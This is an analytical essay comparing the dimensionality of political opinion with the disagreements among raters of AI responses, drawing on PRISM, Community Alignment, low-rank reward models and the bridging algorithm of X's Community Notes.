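The median favorite is the answer with warnings, but 54 of the 100 raters prefer the plain answer to it. Of the same raters, 62 prefer a refusal to the plain answer and 74 prefer the answer with warnings to a refusal, so the majority preference is circular.

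Scaling would not reveal the problem, because private tastes would group the raters differently from prompt to prompt, and the caution line would be the only pattern that recurred over thousands of prompts. An analyst would correctly report one dimension, but the developer would be wrong to infer that the median answer to any given prompt is stable.

### How people learn which opinions go together

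The constraint that does exist among the public still needs an explanation. Basic space theory, which Keith Poole (one of the creators of NOMINATE) helped to develop, offers one. According to the theory, people have positions on a few underlying dimensions and derive their opinions on particular issues from them:

opinion on an issue = starting point + (weight × underlying position) + private part

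Each issue has its own starting point and weight, which are roughly the same for everyone. If the weights on gun control and the minimum wage are both large, people's opinions on the two will be correlated. When the weight on an issue is near zero, people's opinions on it depend almost entirely on the private part, not the underlying position.

The theory explains how hundreds of issues can reduce to one dimension without any whip, but not why the weights are what they are. According to Converse's essay, logic supplies very few of them. The Shakers, a celibate religious community that lived apart from the world, loved machinery and built an early washing machine, though one might have expected them to shun it as the Amish do. The American temperance movement seemed by Converse's time to belong naturally with small-town Republicans, but some eighty years earlier it had important allies on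 the urban left.

Converse thought that very few people put combinations of political beliefs together themselves, and that everyone else receives them as what he called "packages". A person who accepts part of a package hears that the rest follows from it. Many learn which beliefs go together without learning why. Converse suggests that most Americans in the 1950s would have known that Communists were atheists, but that few could have explained the connection.

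Parties and commentators can also bundle two opinions by presenting them as belonging together, and people who hear the message often enough come to hold both. They can then reproduce the bundle even when answering separate survey questions in private. Those who pay little attention to politics miss the message, which fits the weaker constraint among less knowledgeable respondents.

Coppock and Green (2022) report evidence that constraint is partly social even among elites. If a person's opinions depended on one another, changing one should change others connected with it. They found no such adjustment in their sample of elites, although elites' opinions do line up at any given moment. One of their experiments suggests a possible reason for this alignment: elites may be more likely to be scolded for expressing inconsistent positions, a pressure that a rater working alone doesn't face.

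Practice might make raters' judgments more consistent. Converse describes an experiment in which a psychologist scattered the parts of a few logical arguments through a long questionnaire for students, without pointing out the connections. When the students answered it again a week later, their answers were noticeably more consistent. Raters who judge hundreds of responses might likewise settle into habits, and written guidelines from an employer would push them toward the same habits. A single dimension in their ratings would then reflect the work as much as their prior opinions.

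### A different line in other countries

The left-right package varies between countries more than we would expect if it came from human nature. Malka, Lelkes and Soto (2017), in *Are Cultural and Economic Conservatism Positively Correlated?*, examined surveys from 99 countries to see whether people with conservative cultural views also hold right-wing economic views. In most countries they do not. More often, the two correlated negatively, so that people who wanted to protect traditional culture also tended to want the government to protect them economically. Malka and colleagues describe this pattern as a contrast between protection and freedom.

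Supporting both traditional morality and a generous welfare state looks inconsistent on the American left-right scale, but in many countries it is the more typical combination. This supports the view that people learn from political discourse which opinions belong together. It also counts against the strongest form of the reply to the critics, that a single left-right ideology organizes opinion wherever people are free to express it.

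Pooling countries can change the apparent number of dimensions. Suppose a company recruits equal numbers of raters from two countries with the same average opinions. Cultural and economic conservatism correlate at 0.3 in one country and −0.3 in the other. The correlation in the combined data is zero, so an analyst would find two unrelated dimensions, although each country has one weak dimension. American surveys are therefore a poor basis for predicting how the users of a worldwide AI system will disagree.

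### Politics or films

Marble and Tyler anticipated the objection that their statistical model might find one dimension in any data. They point to research that applied similar models to Netflix customers' film ratings, where adding dimensions kept improving predictions up to 30 or 60. Someone who likes one war film may dislike another because of its length, humor or lead actor, and enough people share each of these tastes for a model to detect them.

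Their explanation for the contrast is institutional. They say that the parties "neatly organize policies into two competing bundles", while the entertainment market is much more fragmented. Their evidence suggests that whips, floor agendas and incentives do not account for the difference between politicians and the public, but they think that the parties' bundling is a reason why political opinion has so few dimensions.

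The amount of data may explain part of the contrast. The Netflix dataset contained about 100 million ratings of nearly 18,000 films, whereas the election study asked 28 questions. A taste for slapstick that would be undetectable in 28 answers is easy to detect when someone has rated 200 films. We don't know how many dimensions political opinion would have if people answered thousands of varied questions, including questions on topics such as zoning and fisheries, where parties have given them no cues.

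Rating AI responses could resemble answering a political survey or rating films. When a prompt asks about abortion, raters can draw on a package of opinions that politicians have spent decades assembling. They have no such package for a cover letter, and their preferences over length, warmth and formatting may vary as much as their tastes in films. If the ratings resemble film ratings, they would have many dimensions, and critics of the legislative analogy would be right for the reason they give. Ratings that resemble the public's answers to political surveys would yield a single dimension that predicts few individual judgments. Neither result would justify choosing the median on a single dimension. A developer can measure many shared dimensions and take the median on each, provided raters judge them independently. But if tastes are private and change from prompt to prompt, there are no such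 dimensions to measure, and the developer would have to ask people about each kind of prompt directly.

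## Datasets of AI ratings: what structure raters' disagreements show

Researchers can use preference datasets that record who made each choice to test whether raters disagree along one dimension, along many or in no shared pattern. In the study that most directly separates individual from shared preferences, knowing which rater made a choice did not help to predict it. That is less structure than in surveys of political opinion, where one dimension weakly predicts people's answers. The result doesn't show that raters agree, because noise, private taste or a narrow range of candidate responses could also produce it.

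### Discipline, agendas and bundles in rating work

For the 2023 preference dataset PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries wrote prompts and read responses from up to four of 21 language models (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *PRISM-X*). They rated each response on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", then continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest, so lying about their preferences would have left them talking to a model they liked less.

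Nobody rewarded or punished these raters for voting together, so party discipline has no direct counterpart here, but instructions can have a similar effect. For the Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) trained the raters, tested their attention and audited their written explanations. Such checks catch careless work, but they could also teach raters what kind of answer the auditors like.

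A rubric, a written list of qualities to look for, gives raters shared guidance, somewhat as a party whip does for legislators. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested rubrics on AI judges, language models that compare responses in place of people. They point out that a rubric names the criteria but leaves the judge to decide how much each one matters. With one model, a rubric brought the choices closer to the target labels but moved the weights behind those choices further from the target. People may follow rubrics more faithfully than that model did, but raters told to "consider accuracy and tone" could still disagree about which matters more.

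Rating datasets have their own form of agenda control, because developers choose the prompts and the candidate responses. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, but the organizers asked for some conversations about personal values and some about controversial subjects. The organizers also told the models to keep responses under 50 words, so that length would not sway the ratings. As a result, we can learn little from PRISM about whether people disagree over length, just as we can't learn from floor votes whether legislators are divided over farming if no farm bills reach the floor.

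Like a party platform, an AI response is a bundle, in this case of accuracy, tone, length and values. A rater must judge them all in a single choice and can't combine the facts in one response with the manner of another. Party platforms join the same positions year after year, but the mix of qualities in responses can change from one prompt to the next, so a researcher can use many comparisons to estimate how much each quality matters to a rater. This doesn't work if the qualities always occur together. If every warm response is also long, the researcher can't tell whether a rater prefers warmth or length.

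### Fifteen thousand people choose among four responses

Before building their dataset, Zhang and colleagues ran a survey to compare what people prefer with what language models produce. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 15,000 people in all. Each person saw 20 of the survey's 60 prompts, which were about everyday uses such as travel recommendations and help with writing.

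For each prompt, people picked their favorite of four responses. The researchers prepared three, one at each end of a dimension of human values and one balanced between them. The fourth was a Llama model's default response. For most prompts, the dimension was one of two that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival", a concern with physical and economic security, to "self-expression", an emphasis on individual autonomy.

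Zhang and colleagues scored each choice 0, 0.5 or 1 by its place on the dimension, left out choices of the default response, and averaged each person's scores. In all five countries the averages clustered around the balanced position, but a substantial share of people fell into each of the four combinations of values.

Twenty-one language models then answered the same prompts, and an AI judge scored their answers. In English, nearly all the models' scores were on the secular and self-expressive side of both dimensions. Only 41 percent of people scored at or above the lowest model score on both dimensions. A company that wanted the median position on each dimension would therefore have to make its model's English responses more traditional and more concerned with security.

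Some of the variation between people is probably chance. If the two main dimensions had equal numbers of prompts, each person answered about seven prompts on each. People who picked at random among the three prepared responses would score 0.5 on average, but about one in four of them would score below 0.3 or above 0.7. As with Broockman's survey respondents, a person with an average near the middle also may not have chosen balanced responses.

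The researchers chose the value dimensions in advance, so the survey can't show how many dimensions people's preferences have. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the two dimensions don't cover all the variation in human values. The design suits their aim, which was to show that models miss even some of the best-known differences. The survey also recorded only each person's favorite response. We can't tell whether people who chose the traditional response would have ranked the balanced one second or last, and we would need to know that to test whether their preferences are single-peaked.

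### Candidate responses as an agenda

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would like a chatbot to draw on their faith, and others would prefer secular comfort. If all the candidate responses are secular, the two groups' choices among them reveal nothing about this disagreement.

When a model wrote four responses independently, the set included a traditional response only 15 percent of the time and a survival-oriented one 30 percent of the time, on average across models. Making the models choose their words more randomly did not reliably make either kind appear more often.

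Asking one model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values" did help, raising the share of sets with a traditional response to 60 percent and the share with a survival-oriented one to 53 percent. Zhang and colleagues call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely.

One experiment tested how much the variety of candidate responses matters by training models on PRISM's prompts with different sets of candidates. An AI judge made all the choices and always favored one value, such as tradition, so there was a consistent preference to learn. Models fine-tuned on PRISM's original responses expressed that value better than the untrained model only about as often as chance would predict. With more varied candidates, they did so roughly 70 to 90 percent of the time. No human raters took part, so the results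 are evidence only about the candidates. But they suggest that even if a person had very consistent values, their choices in PRISM would reveal too little about those values for these training methods to learn them.

Critics of agenda control in Congress say it makes votes fit a line better. In AI ratings, control over which responses are compared may have the opposite effect. When the candidate responses are similar, raters get near-ties instead of comparisons on which they hold firm, opposing views, so their ratings look messier than their opinions are.

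*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) fits this pattern. Seven students compared pairs of short stories by recent models of similar quality. The average of five readers' judgments had a reliability of only about 0.27, where 1 is perfect. An earlier study, whose stories differed much more in quality, had reached 0.60.

Community Alignment uses negatively correlated sampling, which may tilt the agenda the other way, toward contrasts in values. Its raters see these contrasts more often than ordinary users would, so a strong value dimension in their choices would partly reflect the instruction given to the model to write diverse responses. Figures from Zhang and colleagues also show that many more of the same items were rated by multiple people than in PRISM.

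| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons by the median rater | 19 | 67 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |

### How a low-rank reward model works

Ordinary scaling relies on many legislators voting on the same bill. PRISM has only one rater per prompt, so researchers need a way to apply what they learn from one prompt to another. Low-rank reward models, which explain everyone's preferences with a small number of shared directions, do this by scoring the text of each response.

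1. A language model turns a prompt and a response into a long list of numbers that represents their content.
2. The method finds *K* shared directions in this list. Each direction φ gives the response one score.
3. Each user *u* has a weight *w* for each direction. The user's reward for response *y* to prompt *x* is the weighted sum of the scores:

   r_u(x, y) = w_u1 · φ₁(x, y) + … + w_uK · φ_K(x, y)

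4. The difference between two rewards gives the probability that the user prefers response A to response B:

   P(A over B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))]

5. A computer adjusts the directions and the weights until the raters' actual choices are as probable as possible.

Suppose there are two directions, one for detail and one for warmth. Response A scores 2 on detail and 0 on warmth, while response B scores 1 on detail and 2 on warmth. A user who gives detail a weight of 1 and warmth a weight of 0.2 has a reward of 2 for A and 1.4 for B, and prefers A with a probability of 65 percent. A second user with the weights swapped has rewards of 0.4 and 2.2, and prefers A with a probability of 14 percent. In real models the directions have no labels, so researchers have to guess what they mean.

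*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) and *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) both present models of this kind; the second method is called PReF. Both can adapt to a new user from a few comparisons because they keep the shared directions fixed and estimate only that user's weights.

### What rank can and cannot say about dimensionality

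The informative result is how held-out accuracy changes as the rank *K* grows. Researchers choose *K*, so a rank of eight does not show that people disagree in eight ways.

The number of directions need not equal the number of dimensions of disagreement. If there is only one direction and everyone weights it positively, all users rank responses in the same order. LoRe requires each user's weights to be positive or zero and to add up to 1, so it needs two directions to represent one dimension of disagreement, while a method that allows negative weights needs only one. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) confirmed this with simulated users who had opposing tastes in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*. With one direction, LoRe predicted 51 percent of the users' choices and a method with negative weights predicted 89 percent. With two directions, LoRe also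 reached 89 percent.

One can mix the individual directions and adjust the weights to match without changing any prediction, so the directions are as arbitrary as the axes fitted to Congress, and medians taken along them would be arbitrary too.

Small panels limit how many dimensions of disagreement a study can find. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) measured the dimensionality of disagreement among three human raters. Their measure is the square of the summed strengths of the separate patterns in the ratings, divided by the sum of the squared strengths. One pattern gives 1, and three equally strong patterns give 9/3, or 3, which is the most three raters can produce. Mukherjee and colleagues warn that the result describes disagreement in a panel of that size, not how many dimensions human judgments of quality have.

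In one special case, each person's reward is a shared score plus a personal weight on a single direction. For any two responses, everyone whose weight is on the same side of a cutoff then prefers the same response. Such preferences are single-crossing, so a developer could use a median rule that resists lying about preferences. This guarantee holds only if the model describes preferences exactly, and models fitted to real ratings still mispredict about a third of choices.

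### Early results and a correction

PReF's accuracy on PRISM improved up to about six directions and then leveled off, but the labels were largely synthetic. The method needs several people to judge the same pair of responses, so Shenfeld and colleagues had language models simulate PRISM's participants and produce 50 judgments per prompt. The six directions may therefore describe how a language model imitates different people rather than how real people disagree. Kirk and colleagues found that such simulated users were far more alike than real ones.

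Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF on 28 volunteers. Each volunteer made 15 choices, from which PReF learned their weights, and then 15 more between a standard GPT-4o response and one adapted to them. They chose the adapted response 67 percent of the time. This result shows that PReF can improve responses, but is weaker evidence that the volunteers wanted different things, because some adaptations might have pleased everyone. A better control would have been a response adapted to another volunteer.

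LoRe's published results on PRISM seemed stronger. Bose and colleagues reported 71.0 percent accuracy, compared with 62.5 percent for a single reward model trained on everyone's choices and 58.0 percent for a standard pretrained one. They had fewer than four training examples per person on average, and the method did equally well on people left out of training.

Eldagla and colleagues found a fault in LoRe's released code. The code stored the response a rater had chosen as ordinary text but the rejected one as a programming list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the chosen response from the punctuation. When they corrected this, held-out accuracy fell from about 98 percent to about 59 percent, no better than the pretrained reward model. They report that correspondence with the LoRe team indicated that the fault had affected the published accuracies.

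Bose and colleagues also reported a smaller gain among 40 workers who had compared summaries of Reddit posts, where LoRe scored 66.5 percent and a shared model scored 63.7 percent. Eldagla and colleagues did not rerun that test, so individual weights may still help when each rater has supplied a lot of data.

### Separating shared from individual preferences

Reward Basis Decomposition, the method that Eldagla and colleagues introduced, splits each user's weights into two parts:

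user's weights = population weights + user's deviation

All raters share the population weights, so setting every rater's deviations to zero leaves one reward model for the whole group. Comparing this model with the full one shows how much the individual deviations contribute. Marble and Tyler applied a similar test to surveys.

They applied the method to 200 English-speaking raters from Community Alignment, who had a median of 225 comparisons each, and to 1,029 people from PRISM, who had roughly a tenth as much data. They held out whole turns of conversation so that no turn appeared in both training and testing. On Community Alignment, they tried ranks from 1 to 20.

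| Method, on Community Alignment | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pretrained reward model | 64% |
| LoRe, after the correction | 61% |
| Population weights only | 67% |
| Population weights and individual deviations | 67% |

The individual deviations changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. LoRe did worse because it memorized its training data, where it was 99.5 percent accurate.

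In several checks, fitting weights to each rater still did not improve predictions. The method penalizes large deviations from the population weights, which might have hidden real differences between raters, but removing the penalty did not help. Neither did restricting the analysis to raters with at least 200 or 250 comparisons. For 60 new raters, the population weights predicted 66.6 percent of choices correctly. Adapting the weights to each rater lowered accuracy to 65.4 percent after 5 comparisons and 66.1 percent after 50. On both datasets, weights fitted to one rater predicted that rater's choices no better than weights fitted to another rater.

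To check whether their method could detect individual preferences where they exist, Eldagla and colleagues simulated 60 users with known tastes who all judged the same responses. The users disagreed on 37 percent of the response pairs. A single set of weights for all users predicted 52 percent of the choices correctly, while each user's own weights predicted 91 percent.

The researchers also tested the method on PRISM with artificial preferences. They kept the numerical representations of the real responses but divided the users into two groups with exactly opposite preferences along one direction. Accuracy rose from 54 percent to 83 percent with only 15 comparisons per user. So if PRISM's participants had divided into two sharply opposed groups along a direction that the representation captures well, the method would very likely have found them.

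An experiment with real users gave a similar result. Kirk and colleagues invited 530 of PRISM's participants back two years later to compare models without knowing which was which. One model was trained on everyone's ratings, and another was also trained on the participant's own. People preferred both to an ordinary model, but the individually trained model did only marginally better than the shared one. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) likewise notes that some studies find models without personalization often match or beat personalized ones, although others report gains.

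On these datasets, even one dimension of individual difference did not improve predictions, unlike on the film ratings, where extra dimensions kept helping. This result is evidence against both one strong ideological dimension among raters and the many shared dimensions that critics of the legislative analogy might expect.

### Three ways to read the null result

The simplest explanation is that raters broadly agree and their remaining disagreements are noise. Eldagla and colleagues randomly split 941 Community Alignment raters into two halves. Weights fitted to one half predicted 67.0 percent of the other half's choices, while weights fitted to that other half predicted 67.2 percent. If this explanation is right, a median rule would have little conflict to settle, and a developer could average the ratings to remove the noise.

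However, the agreement may not extend to other datasets. Weights fitted to PRISM predicted only 59.8 percent of choices on Community Alignment, fewer than the pretrained reward model did. The preferences that raters appear to share depend on which prompts, responses and raters a dataset contains.

Disagreement may also be idiosyncratic, with raters holding firm preferences that follow no shared pattern. When 60 percent of raters choose response A over response B, agreement rates can't distinguish this from uncertainty. Two raters will agree 52 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52) whether everyone is unsure and picks A with a probability of 0.6, or 60 percent firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B. Asking the same raters again later would distinguish the two cases, because unsure raters would repeat their choice only 52 percent of the time, while firm raters always would.

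A dataset in which each person judges each pair once can't distinguish a person's instability from differences between people. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends using repeated records from the same users to do this. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that the same person may judge differently when working conditions change, so repeat tests need some care too. Many political opinions that didn't fit a single dimension proved stable when surveys repeated the questions, so the unpredictable part of AI ratings may not be all noise either.

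Ratings of harmful language offer some evidence that raters' disagreements depend on the item. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) studied how people rate the offensiveness of social media comments. In the two datasets they analyzed in full, no rater characteristic, such as gender or education, had a reliable effect by itself, but in one of them hateful words affected older raters' judgments more than younger raters'. The patterns also varied considerably between datasets. The raters judged comments, not AI responses, but a method that measured only how strict or lenient each rater was overall would have missed the age difference.

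The last possibility is that shared structure exists but the method misses it, for example because the candidate responses rarely reveal it. Suppose raters disagree about religion, but only 3 percent of comparisons involve it. A rater with 225 comparisons would supply about seven relevant ones, which is very little to learn from. Even perfect knowledge of each rater's religious views would add at most 1.5 percentage points of accuracy if opinion were evenly split.

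The questions people ask may also be related to the answers they prefer. If religious users ask about prayer and like devout answers, a model trained on everyone's ratings can learn to favor devout answers to questions about prayer without learning anything about individuals. Kirk and colleagues suggest this as a reason training on pooled data can still suit different people. It is more likely to matter in PRISM, where participants wrote every prompt, than in the part of Community Alignment where many raters judged the same prompts.

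The numerical representation of the responses is a further weakness. Eldagla and colleagues took it from a reward model trained to give one score for everybody, so it may have lost distinctions that don't affect that score. They located eleven named qualities in the representation, but these amounted to only about three and a half independent directions, and those for safety and values were almost identical. The planted preferences were also directions in the representation, so recovering them can't show that it captures every difference people care about. Eldagla and colleagues accept that they may have missed preferences that are weaker or take another form.

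### Seeing differently or weighing differently

Raters might also agree about what each response is like but disagree about which qualities matter most. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) cites psychological research in which people with the same evidence reached different but coherent conclusions because they weighted its parts differently. Disagreement of this kind has several dimensions but is quite orderly. With five qualities, it can have up to four dimensions, since doubling all of a person's weights doesn't change their rankings.

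Cao and colleagues asked 21 AI judges to choose the better of two responses and, separately, to compare the responses on 87 qualities such as clarity and detail. Across 50,013 pairs of responses, two judges agreed on the better response 74 percent of the time and on the individual qualities 88 percent. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans, although all of them found the same plan more specific and nearly all found the other more insightful. The weights on the qualities that best explained each judge's choices were stable across different parts of the data but varied from judge to judge.

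Seven human raters showed a similar pattern in a much smaller test of 21 response pairs. They agreed on the better response 58 percent of the time and on individual qualities 93 percent of the time. Agreement on the better response was low partly because the researchers chose pairs that had divided the AI judges.

The student readers in the study of short stories don't fit this account as well. They compared 60 pairs of stories overall and on five qualities, including authenticity and empathy. Two readers agreed on the better story 52 percent of the time, and the study attributes much of the disagreement to differences in how readers weighed the qualities. But two readers also agreed on which story was more authentic only 53 percent of the time, and on which was more empathetic 59 percent of the time. Readers who disagree this much about the qualities would often disagree about the better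 story even if they all used the same weights. Each reader's overall choices tended to match their judgments on particular qualities, which suggests they were not answering at random. However, the same match would appear if readers first picked a favorite and then judged it better on every quality.

Raters can probably agree more easily about which workout plan is more specific than about which story feels more authentic. In Cao and colleagues' study, agreement was also lower on some of the most important qualities. When two AI judges preferred different responses, they agreed on which was more factually accurate only 64 percent of the time.

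A low-rank reward model can represent stable differences in how raters weight qualities, so the null result on Community Alignment is evidence that such differences were small among those raters, at least for the qualities the model's representation captures. If other groups of raters differ this way, a developer could take the median weight on each quality, as Kleine Buening and colleagues propose. That would help when raters disagree about how much warmth matters in a medical answer, but not when they disagree about whether the answer is correct.

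## Deployed systems that combine many small public judgments

Volunteers on the social network X have rated short fact-checking notes more than 200 million times, one note at a time and with no party leaders to follow. A single dimension fits their disagreements far better than it fits those in the research datasets of AI ratings, where knowing who the rater was did not help predict the ratings. This supports the view that a single dimension can emerge without legislative institutions. But a second dimension also matters on X, and about three quarters of the ratings concern posts about politics. AI companies have also asked the public how chatbots should behave and found broad agreement, but these exercises were not designed to count dimensions.

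### How Community Notes chooses notes

X's Community Notes program began in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch. Contributors write notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. At first a note needed 84 percent helpful ratings to succeed, so a large enough faction could promote any note it liked. In February 2022 the company switched to a "bridging" algorithm, which favors notes that appeal to people who usually disagree. Meta later adopted the same principle. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, people who have disagreed in past ratings must agree that a note is helpful before it appears.

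Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the model behind the algorithm:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

A helpful rating counts as 1, a somewhat helpful one as 0.5 and an unhelpful one as 0. The baseline μ is the same for everyone. The rater term i_u measures how lenient a rater is, and the note term i_n measures how helpful people find the note whatever their viewpoint. The factors f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a line. Their product raises the predicted rating if both are on the same side of zero and lowers it if they are on opposite sides. A computer fits the baseline, terms and factors together to match the ratings as closely as it can, without using the text of the notes or the politics of the raters.

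Suppose the baseline is 0.2. Rater 1 is slightly lenient, with a rater term of 0.05 and a factor of 0.8. Rater 2 has a rater term of 0 and a factor of −0.8. Note A has a note term of 0.3 and a factor of 0.5, and note B has a note term of 0.5 and a factor of 0.1.

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.2 + 0.05 + 0.3 + 0.40 = 0.95 | 0.2 + 0 + 0.3 − 0.40 = 0.10 |
| Note B | 0.2 + 0.05 + 0.5 + 0.08 = 0.83 | 0.2 + 0 + 0.5 − 0.08 = 0.62 |

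If 90 of 100 raters resemble rater 1 and the rest resemble rater 2, note A has a higher average rating than note B (0.87 against 0.81). But the original version of the algorithm published only notes with a note term of at least 0.40, so it would have published B and not A.

Unlike a median rule, the bridging rule picks the note that a rater at zero would prefer, however many people are on each side. In a model with one factor, the median rater's choice between two notes is also the majority's choice, and here both prefer note A. The bridging rule could appeal to a developer who worries that the median depends too much on who signs up.

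But the ratings don't determine where zero is. If we moved the zero point to rater 1's position, the two raters' factors would become 0 and −1.6, and the note terms would become 0.70 for A and 0.58 for B. Every prediction in the table would stay the same, but A would outrank B. The algorithm sets the zero point by penalizing large values, and it penalizes the note and rater terms five times as heavily as the factors. As a result, it tends to attribute a one-sided note's popularity to the factor rather than the note term. The neutral point therefore depends on an engineering decision as well as on what people think.

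### What the factor measures

The strongest evidence that the line is political comes from Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*. They refitted the model to the ratings X had released by March 2025. Separately, they estimated each X account's politics from the members of parliament it followed. They then checked whether the politics of a post's author predicted which side of zero the notes on that post fell on.

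In the United States it did so fairly well. When one note had a positive factor and another had a negative one, the authors' left-right positions put the two in the right order 82 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Of the notes on posts by Republican members of Congress, 95 percent had a negative factor, while 95 percent of those on Democratic members' posts had a positive one.

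These figures describe the people whose posts attracted notes. X publishes nothing about the politics of the people who rate the notes, so the evidence on them is less direct. Contributors whose factors were on one side of zero tended to find notes correcting left-leaning accounts helpful and notes correcting right-leaning accounts unhelpful, and contributors on the other side did the reverse. The factors of contributors who cited a news outlet also correlated at 0.74 with an independent rating of that outlet's political bias.

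Bouchaud and Ramaciotti repeated the comparison in 13 countries, using in each the dimension that best explained which politicians people followed. Accuracy averaged 81 percent and ranged from 73 percent in Israel to 85 percent in Poland. In Japan and Brazil, the dimension partly separated critics of elites and institutions from everyone else, as well as left from right.

One factor can follow a different divide in each country because most people rate notes in their own language. If Polish and Brazilian contributors almost never rate the same notes, the model can place each group on its own line and still record each person's position as a single number. A good worldwide fit is therefore compatible with the survey evidence that the views grouped as left or right differ between countries. But when a company asks people in many countries to judge the same AI responses, a single number would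 have to represent several divides at once.

### A second factor

Wojcik and colleagues tried adding a second factor in the pilot, when they had only 124,241 usable ratings. The second factor reduced the prediction error on held-out ratings from 0.076 to 0.073. They kept one factor to avoid overfitting and to make the results easier to interpret and reproduce, but expected to add more factors as the program grew.

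In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) report that X has since added separate models for topics and for groups of users, but that each still uses one factor. They fitted the basic model to 55.7 million ratings from July 2026, using up to three factors, and hid 2 percent of the ratings to test the predictions. The table gives the root mean squared error, which is roughly the typical size of a miss on the scale from 0 to 1. The last column is calculated from these errors.

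| Factors | Held-out error | Squared error removed, compared with no factors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.377 | – |
| 1 | 0.309 | 33% |
| 2 | 0.290 | 41% |
| 3 | 0.289 | 41% |

The first factor removes a third of the squared error left after the model has allowed for how lenient each rater is and how good each note is. One reason it helps here, when individual differences did not help with AI ratings, may be that many people rated the same notes. The median note in Andreou and Sirivianos's main dataset had 37 ratings, so the model could learn a note's position from other people's reactions to it. In datasets where few people judge the same response, a model must estimate the position from the text.

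The second factor reduces the error about a quarter as much as the first, and the third adds almost nothing. To check the second factor, Andreou and Sirivianos shuffled the ratings at random, which destroys any real pattern. The second factor then no longer improved predictions, but the two factors still each accounted for half of the variation in the notes' positions. Counting dimensions by how much variation each accounts for would therefore have given two equal dimensions in random data.

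They also tested whether the second factor only reflected the subjects of the notes. They estimated each rater's two positions from notes on eight topics and used them to predict ratings of notes on two others, COVID and Ukraine. Using the first position reduced the prediction error on COVID notes from 0.384 to 0.335, and adding the second reduced it to 0.271. The results for Ukraine were similar. Raters therefore seem to have a second viewpoint that stays with them across topics.

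Andreou and Sirivianos interpret that viewpoint as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets, because notes on COVID and Ukraine lie farthest out on it. This interpretation is uncertain because they did not measure trust directly, and the second dimension in the test on new topics only weakly matched the one in their main analysis. The difference could be partly regional or linguistic. It could also partly reflect a curve in the first dimension, if raters at both political extremes react alike and those in the middle react differently. Such a curve would be a problem for a median rule, because some notes would appeal to raters at both extremes but not to those in the middle.

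The number of dimensions also depends on the topic. Notes on immigration, elections and guns vary almost entirely along the first dimension, whereas notes on Ukraine and on Israel and Gaza vary about equally along the first and second. A single model fitted to all the notes describes disagreement about immigration, elections and guns well but misses much of the disagreement about the two wars.

Raters active enough for the model to place reliably, those with 50 or more ratings, form two camps. Their positions have two peaks on the first dimension and one on the second. In the simulated legislatures, two distant camps made other dimensions nearly invisible. On X, the second dimension improves predictions despite the camps, so it is harder to dismiss, although smaller dimensions could still be hidden.

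Leaving out the second dimension can misrepresent what people think of a note. Andreou and Sirivianos looked at notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided raters politically. X published 72 percent of those that also caused little disagreement on the second dimension, but only 12 percent of those that caused the most. Adding a factor to the present rule would not have published the rest of the divisive notes, because their note terms are low in both versions of the model. But the one-factor version records them as mildly unpopular with everyone, when one group of raters likes them. An AI developer could make the same mistake with a style of answer that some users love and others hate.

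### How much of the line comes from politics

The raters on X have no party whips, but they mostly judge material on which parties disagree. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti classified 65 percent of the posts with notes as political, and those posts accounted for 77 percent of the ratings. Sports was the next largest category, with 6 percent of the posts.

We can't tell from the overall fit whether the line extends to other subjects. Suppose ratings on political and nonpolitical posts are equally hard to predict without any factors. If the first factor removed 43 percent of the squared error on political posts and none on nonpolitical posts, it would remove 33 percent overall, which is the figure in the table.

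Differences between topics suggest that the line does weaken. On the first dimension, the average note about immigration was 0.53 from zero, and the average note about elections was 0.50. The average distance was 0.27 for scams and 0.28 for AI and technology, a category that includes notes mentioning deepfakes or ChatGPT. Even these smaller distances may overstate the political disagreement, because the average ignores which side of zero a note is on, and random error alone would make it positive. Keyword matching assigned only 21 percent of notes to any topic, so we know little about the rest.

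Contributors choose what to rate, which probably makes a single dimension fit their ratings even better. Wojcik and colleagues found that most ratings came from people who encountered a post while using the site normally. They also cite earlier research in which contributors tended to rate posts from the other political side. Someone with no opinion about a post on immigration can scroll past it, while a paid AI rater has to judge each item they are given. The most active tenth of raters on X supply 62 percent of the ratings, and in surveys, too, a single dimension describes politically engaged people best.

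Community Notes is therefore good evidence about AI prompts that resemble political posts. A chatbot's summary of an immigration bill will probably divide raters along much the same line as Community Notes raters, whether or not anyone organizes them. For a request to shorten a cover letter, a model fitted only to notes on subjects such as scams and sports would be a more useful comparison.

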